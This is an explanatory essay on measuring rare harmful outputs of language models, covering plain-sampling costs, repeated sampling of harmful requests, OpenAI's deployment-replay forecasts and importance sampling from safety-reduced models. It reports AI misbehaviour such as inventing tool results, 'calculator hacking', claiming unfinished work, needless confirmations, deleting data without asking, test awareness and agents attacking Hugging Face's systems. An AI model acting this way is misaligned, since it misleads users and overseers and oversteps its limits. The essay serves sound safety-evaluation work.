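# Why rare outputs of language models are hard to evaluate

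## Rare outputs and the cost of finding them by plain sampling

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. It picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this mostly works. Some unwanted replies are still possible, though very unlikely. A failure that occurs once in a million replies will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce it about a thousand times a day.

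The direct way to estimate how often a model gives bad replies is to draw a great many replies from the unmodified model and count the bad ones. This is plain sampling, which statisticians also call naive Monte Carlo. The model under study is the target model. A sample is one complete reply, or one complete run if the model works as an agent that takes actions with software tools. A failure is a sample that meets a stated definition of unwanted behaviour, as judged by a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model). Plain sampling needs no theory of the model and no access to its inner workings, but drawing and grading so many samples is expensive.

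### How a model draws an answer

At each position in the reply, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With a score z_i for token i and a setting T, the temperature:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything that came before (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*).

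Temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Suppose the top token scores 7 points above the second, and the rest are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the second token appears about once in 1,100 draws. At 0.5, the gap effectively doubles, and the second token appears about once in 1.2 million draws. At 2, it appears about once in 34. At zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding, so the second token never appears.

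A small difference early in a reply can determine whether the model refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show two replies from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to the same request for help in making a fake ID or passport. In one, the model declines. In the other, it offers general information, warns that forgery is illegal, and then starts on the steps. The replies first differ at the second word, which is "can't" in the refusal and "can" in the other. Because the model computes each new token from the text so far, it tends to keep helping once it has opened with an offer of help. If such an opening has a probability of one in 5,000, the model will typically refuse the same request thousands of times before it answers, with no change to the prompt or the model.

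Training cannot push an output's probability to zero, because softmax gives every token some positive probability, however low its score. The exception is that some services remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Dorman and colleagues point out that many newly trained models frequently produce undesirable text, and that later safety training moves this text into the tail of the distribution, where it is improbable but still possible.

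Lowering the temperature helps only partly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the most stable refusal behaviour at temperature zero, but *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every temperature it tested. With greedy decoding, the model gives its highest-ranked reply every time, and for some prompts that reply is harmful.

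### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because hardly anyone types the prompt that reliably causes it, such as an odd phrasing or an unusual combination of instructions. A failure can also be rare on a common prompt, if the model handles that prompt well nearly every time.

Two quantities keep these cases apart. The per-prompt probability, p(c), is the chance that one fixed prompt c yields a failure when the model answers it once. The population rate is the share of failures over a stated distribution of prompts, with one output for each prompt. It is an average of the per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs:

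population rate = Σ_c (share of prompt c) × p(c)

Two hypothetical models have the same population rate of one in a million. Model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each sample, whatever the prompt. Sending 3 million different prompts once each has a 95% chance of catching a failure in either model. Sending 300 prompts 10,000 times each uses the same number of samples and still has a 95% chance of catching a failure in model B, but only about a 0.03% chance in model A, because the bad prompt is unlikely to be among the 300. Once model A's bad prompt is known, however, a single sample confirms the failure, whereas model B has no prompt that reliably reproduces it.

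Angell and colleagues describe the same division as two axes of safety evaluation, inputs and outputs, and argue that existing work has focused mostly on inputs. Testers collect a varied set of prompts, or search for hostile ones, and draw one reply or a handful from each. With a single reply, a prompt's observed failure rate can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes. Such a test cannot distinguish a prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies from one that never fails.

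Single-reply tests are still useful. If the test prompts resemble the prompts of interest, sampling one reply to each gives a sound estimate of the population rate, which a developer needs to predict how much harm to expect across all users. The per-prompt probability matters more when a user can resend the same request until it works. An evaluator has to choose which of the two numbers to estimate before deciding how to divide a testing budget between more prompts and more samples per prompt.

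### What plain sampling costs

Let p be the probability that a sample is a failure. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of n samples fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples, (1 − p)^n, is very nearly e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. A million samples give only a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, because np is 1. For a 95% chance, np has to reach the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so detection takes about 3/p samples. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

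The same equation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples would be less than 5%, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as simple and very accurate for large n. After 1,000 samples with no failures, the exact bound is 0.00299, compared with 0.003 from the rule. After ten, it is 0.26, compared with 0.3.

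The rule has a long history in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against treating an operation as safe because no patient has been harmed yet. The same warning applies to testing language models. Every test has a detection floor, the lowest rate at which it is likely to show at least one failure, and for plain sampling that floor is also about 3/n. A clean result gives almost no information about how far below the floor the true rate is. For example, a thousand clean samples are the expected result whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

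Measuring a rate costs much more than catching a single failure. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by n, and its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

The relative error of the estimated failure rate depends only on the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, or about 100/p samples if each sample fails with probability p. The 95% interval then extends about 20% to either side of the estimate. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. An evaluator who needs only the order of magnitude can stop at around ten failures, or about 10/p samples.

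If p is one in a million, detection takes 3 million samples and a 10% estimate takes 100 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at $20 per million output tokens, so a 500-token reply costs one cent. The last column of the table is for a target model that works as an agent, at an assumed cost of $10 per run.

| Aim, for a failure rate of one in a million | Samples | Replies of 500 tokens | Agent runs at $10 |
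|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing one failure | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Estimate with 10% relative error | 100 million | $1 million | $1 billion |

These sums leave out grading. A grader that reads every 500-token reply at Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens would add $6,000 to the cost of detection and $200,000 to the cost of the estimate, excluding the grader's own output. Five hundred tokens is also a low figure for reply length, because Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers and users cannot switch this off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

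The totals depend a good deal on the model's price. Anthropic halves its rates for work submitted in batches, which lowers the two chat figures to $15,000 and $500,000. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs $50 per million output tokens, and at that rate the chat figures would be $75,000 and $2.5 million. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, they would be $750 and $25,000 for short prompts. But an evaluator can't switch to a cheaper model, because the replies have to come from the model being tested. A developer testing its own model pays for computing time, presumably below list price.

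For chat replies, a large company can afford to detect a one-in-a-million output, but estimating its rate well is painfully expensive. For agents, both are unaffordable, even if runs were cheaper. Anthropic's worked example of a one-hour coding session costs $0.58, far below the assumed $10, but 3 million such sessions would still cost $1.74 million. Anthropic's batch discount does not apply to its managed agent sessions. The $30,000 that buys enough chat replies to detect a one-in-a-million output buys only 3,000 agent runs at $10 each, enough to detect outputs that occur at least once in a thousand runs.

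### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues tested whether safety-trained models have per-prompt probabilities of harmful output that are practically zero, in which case the arithmetic would matter little. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open models with safety training: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They used no jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, for about 15.7 million sampled outputs. A small language model that the benchmark's makers had trained for grading scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful.

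| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, greedy | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from five requests to about 232. The right-hand column counts a request that failed once in 10,000 tries the same as one that fails half the time, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the chance that a user who sends one of these requests once will get a harmful answer. For many requests that chance is tiny, but the experiment shows that it is seldom low enough to ignore if someone can keep asking.

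The comparison also changes both the number of replies and the temperature, so some of the jump may come from leaving greedy decoding. But repetition must account for much of it, because the share of requests with a harmful reply kept rising for all five models as samples accumulated at a constant temperature. Grader mistakes may also contribute, since a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would by itself mark about 63% of the requests as having a harmful reply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, with 50 requests and 100 replies to each, the share of requests counted as successful attacks ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the grader.

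Repeated sampling also changed the safety ranking. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed, and by 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. The order can reverse like this when one model has more requests with a moderate chance of failure and the other has more with a very small chance. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people will ask, and a benchmark that draws one reply per request only measures the case where they ask once.

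Papers disagree to some extent about how many replies an evaluation should sample per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* reports that relying on a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three replies for each. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* warns that three or fewer do not guarantee failure-free behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice, and that sampling more mainly adds cost.

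By the detection formula, three replies have a 95% chance of exposing a failure only if its probability is above about 63%. With 100 replies, that threshold falls to about 3%, and with 10,000 to about 0.03%. A few replies can show whether a model usually refuses a prompt, which may be enough for a benchmark of typical behaviour. But they can't be used to assess the failures in the right-hand column of the table, many of which 100 replies would also have missed.

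Even 10,000 replies give only rough estimates of the individual probabilities. If ten of them are failures, the estimate is 0.001 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018, nearly a fourfold range. (The paper's footnote gives the upper end as 0.00018, which must be a misprint because it is lower than the estimate itself.) With one failure in 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a factor of more than 200. The experiment is therefore good evidence that low, non-zero probabilities are widespread in these models, but it doesn't show precisely how low any particular one is. At a cent a reply, the experiment's outputs would have cost about $157,000.

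The five models are also small by current standards, and the experiment covered single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before replying. The results do not show whether the largest commercial systems follow the same pattern, or at what probabilities. Repeating the experiment on those systems would cost more per sample, and it would take more samples if their failures are rarer.

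### Tests in the thousands, use in the billions

Current tests use far fewer samples than that experiment, though each sample is usually much richer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit as its most comprehensive alignment test, covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the number at roughly 2,000. If a behaviour appeared in none of 2,000 independent scenarios, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of 0.0015, or about one in 670.

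In August 2025, the Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *OpenAI*, relayed a CNBC report that ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, by the company's own figures. OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 3 billion replies a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 3,000 failures daily. To show by plain sampling, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once a day, a tester would need 9 billion samples without a failure. That equals three days of the service's traffic and would cost $90 million at a cent per sample.

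Designers of audit scenarios try to provoke bad behaviour, while most real messages are harmless requests for help with things like an email or homework, so multiplying 0.0015 by 3 billion to estimate millions of failures a day would be misleading. The difference is smaller for hostile users, who also try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during an evaluation, and so looks entirely ineffective, but works after a million attempts in the real world.

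Researchers disagree about how to handle a gap of this size. Some replay real conversations and accept that they can't reliably detect failures below a certain rate. Others sample from a less safe version of the model and reweight the results, approach the failure in stages, extrapolate from more common failures, or use the network's internals. Some don't try to estimate the rate and search for a single example instead.

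## Replaying real conversations and accepting a detection floor

A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know how often it will fail in ordinary ways, such as inventing a fact, claiming a search it never ran or writing something abusive, and whether it will do so more often than the model it replaces. In ChatGPT, failures like these occur between a few and a few hundred times per 100,000 replies. Plain sampling can count them at a reasonable cost, as long as the test prompts resemble what users will send.

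The simplest way to get such prompts is to take them from real conversations. Many safety tests instead use prompts that someone wrote or picked for being difficult. These are useful for stress-testing, but someone has to think of a failure before writing a test for it, and the failure rate on difficult prompts isn't the rate users will encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes this warning about the company's own difficult prompts. A random sample of real conversations reflects what people ask and how often, so it can reveal unforeseen failures, and its share of bad replies directly estimates the rate across all conversations. Testers can widen coverage by replaying more conversations.

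OpenAI has tested this idea on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method called deployment simulation and compare its forecasts with what happened after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers start with conversations from a model that people already use. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them a prefix. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the live product. For instance, if someone asked GPT-5.2 a series of questions about a tax return, a replay might keep the first three questions and the first two answers, and have GPT-5.4 answer the third question.

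An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any important ones, writes grading instructions for each category, and freezes the instructions so that a change in grading can't be mistaken for a change in the model. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the team runs the same graders on the model's real traffic and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

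Write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic, and r(X) for the rate when X answers its own users. The forecast for GPT-5.4 then rests on the approximation

r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2)

The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show problems that develop over several exchanges with the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

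The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that calls the models directly. They tracked 20 categories, using GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or sexual material, and most of the other nine cover deception or shirking, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

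### Forecasts against outcomes

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test. The team filed a first set on March 6, 2026, six days before the two-week measurement period began. It then made the replay environment more realistic and filed a second set on April 20, after the period had ended but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the second set to the results, but it made that set after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

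One comparison tested replay against OpenAI's existing benchmark of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content, and in 13 cases the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay gave the right direction in 12 of those cases (92%) and the benchmark in seven (54%). Three of the benchmark's six misses concern extremist content, where it recorded an unsafe rate of 0.0% for every model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to nine out of ten against seven out of ten. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the benchmark in 16 (59%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* opens with a summary that gives 92% as the success rate for error trends in general, but that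 figure covers only the larger changes.

Replay also gives a rate, which a benchmark of difficult prompts can't do directly. OpenAI's post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would then get a forecast of 15 or 6.7, which is close enough for most decisions about a release. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table gives some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

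| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
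| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's measured rate, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

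A much simpler forecast also proved hard to beat, namely that every behaviour will be as common with GPT-5.4 as it was with GPT-5.2. To compare the two, the team scored each forecast rate p by how surprising it made the observed count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here K is the number of flagged replies among N sampled ones, and a lower score is better. Replay scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the claim that replay is more accurate overall (p = 0.66). Common behaviours largely determine this average. Replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average by more than the entire gap between the two methods, and its good forecast for tool results offset nearly all of that loss.

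Replay's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that replay has a fairly constant bias, which matters most when the true rate has hardly changed. This explanation is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so the result for those 11 is less useful than it looks. But a forecast of no change can never warn of an increase, and developers test new models in large part to find increases. It also can't be made for a kind of failure that appears for the first time, because there is no earlier rate to carry forward.

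Replay forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the benchmark of difficult prompts did, though the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The researchers derived the benchmark's forecasts by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. In the April forecasts, replay was more accurate in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the benchmark's forecasts, which reduced the result to six of nine (p = 0.047). They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they don't present the corrected figure as confirmation.

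The evidence that the audit can find new failures comes from one case, calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have caught it before the real release. The result is retrospective and concerns a fairly common behaviour, and they describe it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour.

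The same graders produce both the forecasts and the outcomes, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either rate is right. A grader that overlooks half of all fabricated facts would do so in both the replay and the live traffic. False alarms matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000, that adds 2 per 100,000 to every rate in the table, which is negligible for fabricated facts but larger than the forecast for calculator hacking. Several categories also require the grader to read the model's private reasoning, so they would become harder to measure if future models reasoned less openly.

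### An unfaithful copy or different prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different prompts than they sent the old one. Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, the team could separate these causes by replaying that traffic through GPT-5.4.

| Comparison | What differs | Error it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| r(5.4 → 5.4) with r(5.4) | The environment | Unfaithful replay |
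| r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4) | The prefixes | Changed prompts |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4) | Both | Full forecast error |

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replay was faithful.

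If engineering faults cause most of the error, OpenAI can expect to reduce it. But the small effect of changed prompts was measured across successive versions of one product, released months apart to much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if models suddenly became much more capable. A new tool, a change in the product or even the school year can alter what people ask.

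Rates also drift while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model) may explain some of this. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

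### Replaying agents without touching live systems

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return, and a single run can include hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding every file, website and database as it stood during the original run is often impossible. Letting an untested model act on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 runs in which its own employees used Codex, its coding agent. The simulator was given the original run, so that it could return the same result for an identical command. It could also execute commands in a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time of the run, search a database of past tool calls and their responses, and access network services in read-only mode.

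To test realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs with the same beginning, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had them all. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated run 50% of the time. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. Simulated runs can also look realistic but misbehave at a different rate from real ones. The researchers got more direct evidence by replaying GPT-5.4's own runs with GPT-5.4. The resulting misbehaviour rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

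The simulator probably works worst for new kinds of failure, where it matters most. The original run is a good guide while the new model issues similar commands, but it helps less once the new model does something different, which may well be how a new kind of failure begins.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI included experimental forecasts of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and featured the method more prominently in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI replayed the same kind of traffic with both the old model and the new one and compared the two simulations. A bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out, which addresses the weakness that "no change" had exposed. The company forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses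 would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 with no correction for the number of categories, so about one unchanged category in ten could appear to have changed by chance.

Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic gave rates closer to the live ones than the earlier study's worst cases would suggest, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI also reported that it had since changed the simulation too much to fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card, although supporters of the method argue that its forecasts can be checked after release.

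The clearest later result concerns coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 54,218 internal Codex tasks that the company replayed with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 70%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra showed awareness of being tested in its reasoning more often than Sol did, but the reduction was about the same in tasks where neither model showed such awareness.

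The monitor flagged neither model at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 runs without a level 4 flag give an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such behaviour, assuming the monitor would recognise it.

### How rare is too rare

OpenAI puts the floor of its ChatGPT experiments at one in 200,000 messages and says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer. That figure matches the size of the samples from the earlier models, but it is optimistic. By the rule of three, 200,000 replies have a 95% chance of including a failure only if it occurs at least once in about 67,000 replies. Estimates can be unreliable even for rates above this floor. The forecast for extremist content with GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three flagged replies in the sample, and the measured rate was 4.6 per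 100,000.

Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more examples than counting a known one. For the audit of GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that they would notice any new type of failure that appeared at least ten times. They then chose a threshold frequency that would give them a 95% chance of catching every type above it, if there were at most ten such types. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average.

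At 3 billion replies a day, a failure at the one-in-200,000 floor would happen 15,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failure is a needless question to the user, but not if it is help with a weapon. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A run of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million.

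They propose replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose all the failures in this example occur in a group that makes up one in a thousand conversations, such as those about a particular dangerous subject. The failure rate within that group is one in 10,000, so 30,000 replays from it give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and dividing the group's rate by a thousand gives the overall rate. This saves replays only if the failures occur in the chosen group, so the tester must again guess in advance what might go wrong.

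Williams and colleagues therefore want targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) to continue alongside replay. They also note that oversampling can't help with failures that depend on abilities no earlier conversation required. The Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked that company's systems, shows how far a dangerous context can be from ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking tasks. Even a very large sample of ChatGPT conversations probably wouldn't contain anything similar.

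## Sampling from a less safe model and reweighting

A tester who replays conversations through the target model has to wait for it to fail. Importance sampling avoids the wait by drawing replies from a second model, the proposal model, which fails much more often. The proposal is usually the target with some of its safety training undone. To correct for the higher failure rate, the tester calculates how much more likely the proposal was than the target to write each reply, and scales each failure down by that factor. The average result over many repetitions of the test equals the target's true failure rate. Engineers and financial analysts have used this kind of correction for decades.

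### Why the correction works

Take one fixed prompt c. Let P(x) be the probability that the target answers it with reply x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The per-prompt probability is the total probability of all the failing replies:

p(c) = Σ_x P(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

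p(c) = Σ_x Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

This second sum is an average over the proposal's replies, in which each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) and every other reply counts zero. The tester can therefore draw n replies from the proposal and compute

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) h(x_i), with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

Each term has an expected value of p(c), so the estimate does too, which makes it unbiased. The ratio w(x) is called the importance weight. If the proposal is 5,000 times more likely than the target to write a certain failure, that failure has a weight of 1/5,000.

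To compute the weight, the tester runs the target model over a reply that the proposal model has already generated and records the probability the target assigns to each token. The temperature and other sampling settings have to match those of the real service, or P(x) will not be the probability that the service produces that reply.

The identity holds only if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can, so Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x)h(x) is. If the proposal can never write some failing reply that the target can, the estimate omits that reply and will be too low. Softmax normally ensures the condition is met, since it gives every token some probability. But a proposal can meet the condition and still be useless in practice, for example if it writes a common failure only once in a trillion samples.

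There is a perfect proposal, at least on paper:

Q*(x) = P(x) h(x) / p(c)

This model would write only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Every sample would have a weight of p(c), so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build it, because the formula contains the unknown p(c) and sampling from it would require knowing in advance which replies fail. A good proposal approximates this model by failing often, with failures that resemble the target's.

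### A proposal that works and one that misleads

Suppose the target model fails with probability 0.0001, and the proposal model fails half the time, with each kind of failure making up the same share of failures in both models. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A run of 500 samples contains about 250 failures, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. The number of failures typically varies by about 11 from run to run, so the relative error is about 4.5%. Sampling directly from the target takes about 5 million samples to reach the same precision.

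Suppose the target fails equally often in two ways, by helping with the harmful request outright and by opening with a refusal but then giving the instructions anyway. The proposal rarely refuses because its safety training has been undone, so it produces the second kind of reply only once in 10,000 samples.

| Kind of failure | Probability, target | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
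| Helps from the start | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Refuses, then helps | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

About 95% of 500-sample runs contain no mixed reply. They give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value, and a tester can't detect the problem from the data because all the observed weights are equal and the calculated relative error is still about 4.5%. In a run that does contain a mixed reply, that reply adds 0.5/500, or 0.001, to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. The errors cancel exactly over all possible runs, but this does little to help a tester who does only one run.

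Reaching a true relative error of 4.5% takes about 1.25 million samples with this proposal, a quarter as many as with plain sampling. If the proposal produced mixed replies only once in 100,000 samples, it would require 2.5 times as many samples as plain sampling.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. In terms of relative error, their result is

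(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D (a chi-square divergence) measures how far the proportions among its failures differ from those among the target's. In the first example, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the bracket equals 1. In the second, D is about 1,250 and the bracket is about 2,500. Making the proposal fail more often could at best halve the bracket.

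The proposal hardly ever produces the replies that contribute most to D, so D can look small in a sample when it is very large. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't prove that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

High estimates are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. An estimate can't be negative and its average is the true rate, so the chance of getting an estimate at least 20 times the true rate is at most 1 in 20, however bad the proposal is. A high estimate is thus real evidence that the rate is not negligible. There is no comparable guarantee against estimates that are far too low, which is a problem for a developer who wants to show that a failure is rare, because that requires an upper bound on the rate.

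Defensive sampling, a common safeguard, draws a fixed share of the replies from the target itself. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which removes the most extreme errors. But if the proposal never produces a certain kind of failure, only that 10% of the samples can contain it, so the detection floor for that failure is ten times higher than if every sample had come from the target.

### Why long replies are harder

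The probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities, so its weight is a product of ratios, one for each token, between the two models' probabilities. Small differences between the models therefore multiply. Suppose the ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, with its logarithm normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently at each token. Then n samples of L tokens carry about as much information as n × e^(−0.01L) equally weighted ones.

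At 100 tokens, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 370. At 500 tokens, it falls to about seven, and at 1,000 tokens, it takes about 22,000 samples to reach an effective sample size of one. A few replies with enormous weights then determine the estimate, and the sample may not include any of them. Real token ratios are not independent or so neatly distributed, but the same problem arises. For long replies, the proposal has to differ from the target at as few tokens as possible, or by very little.

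### Steering a model away from refusals

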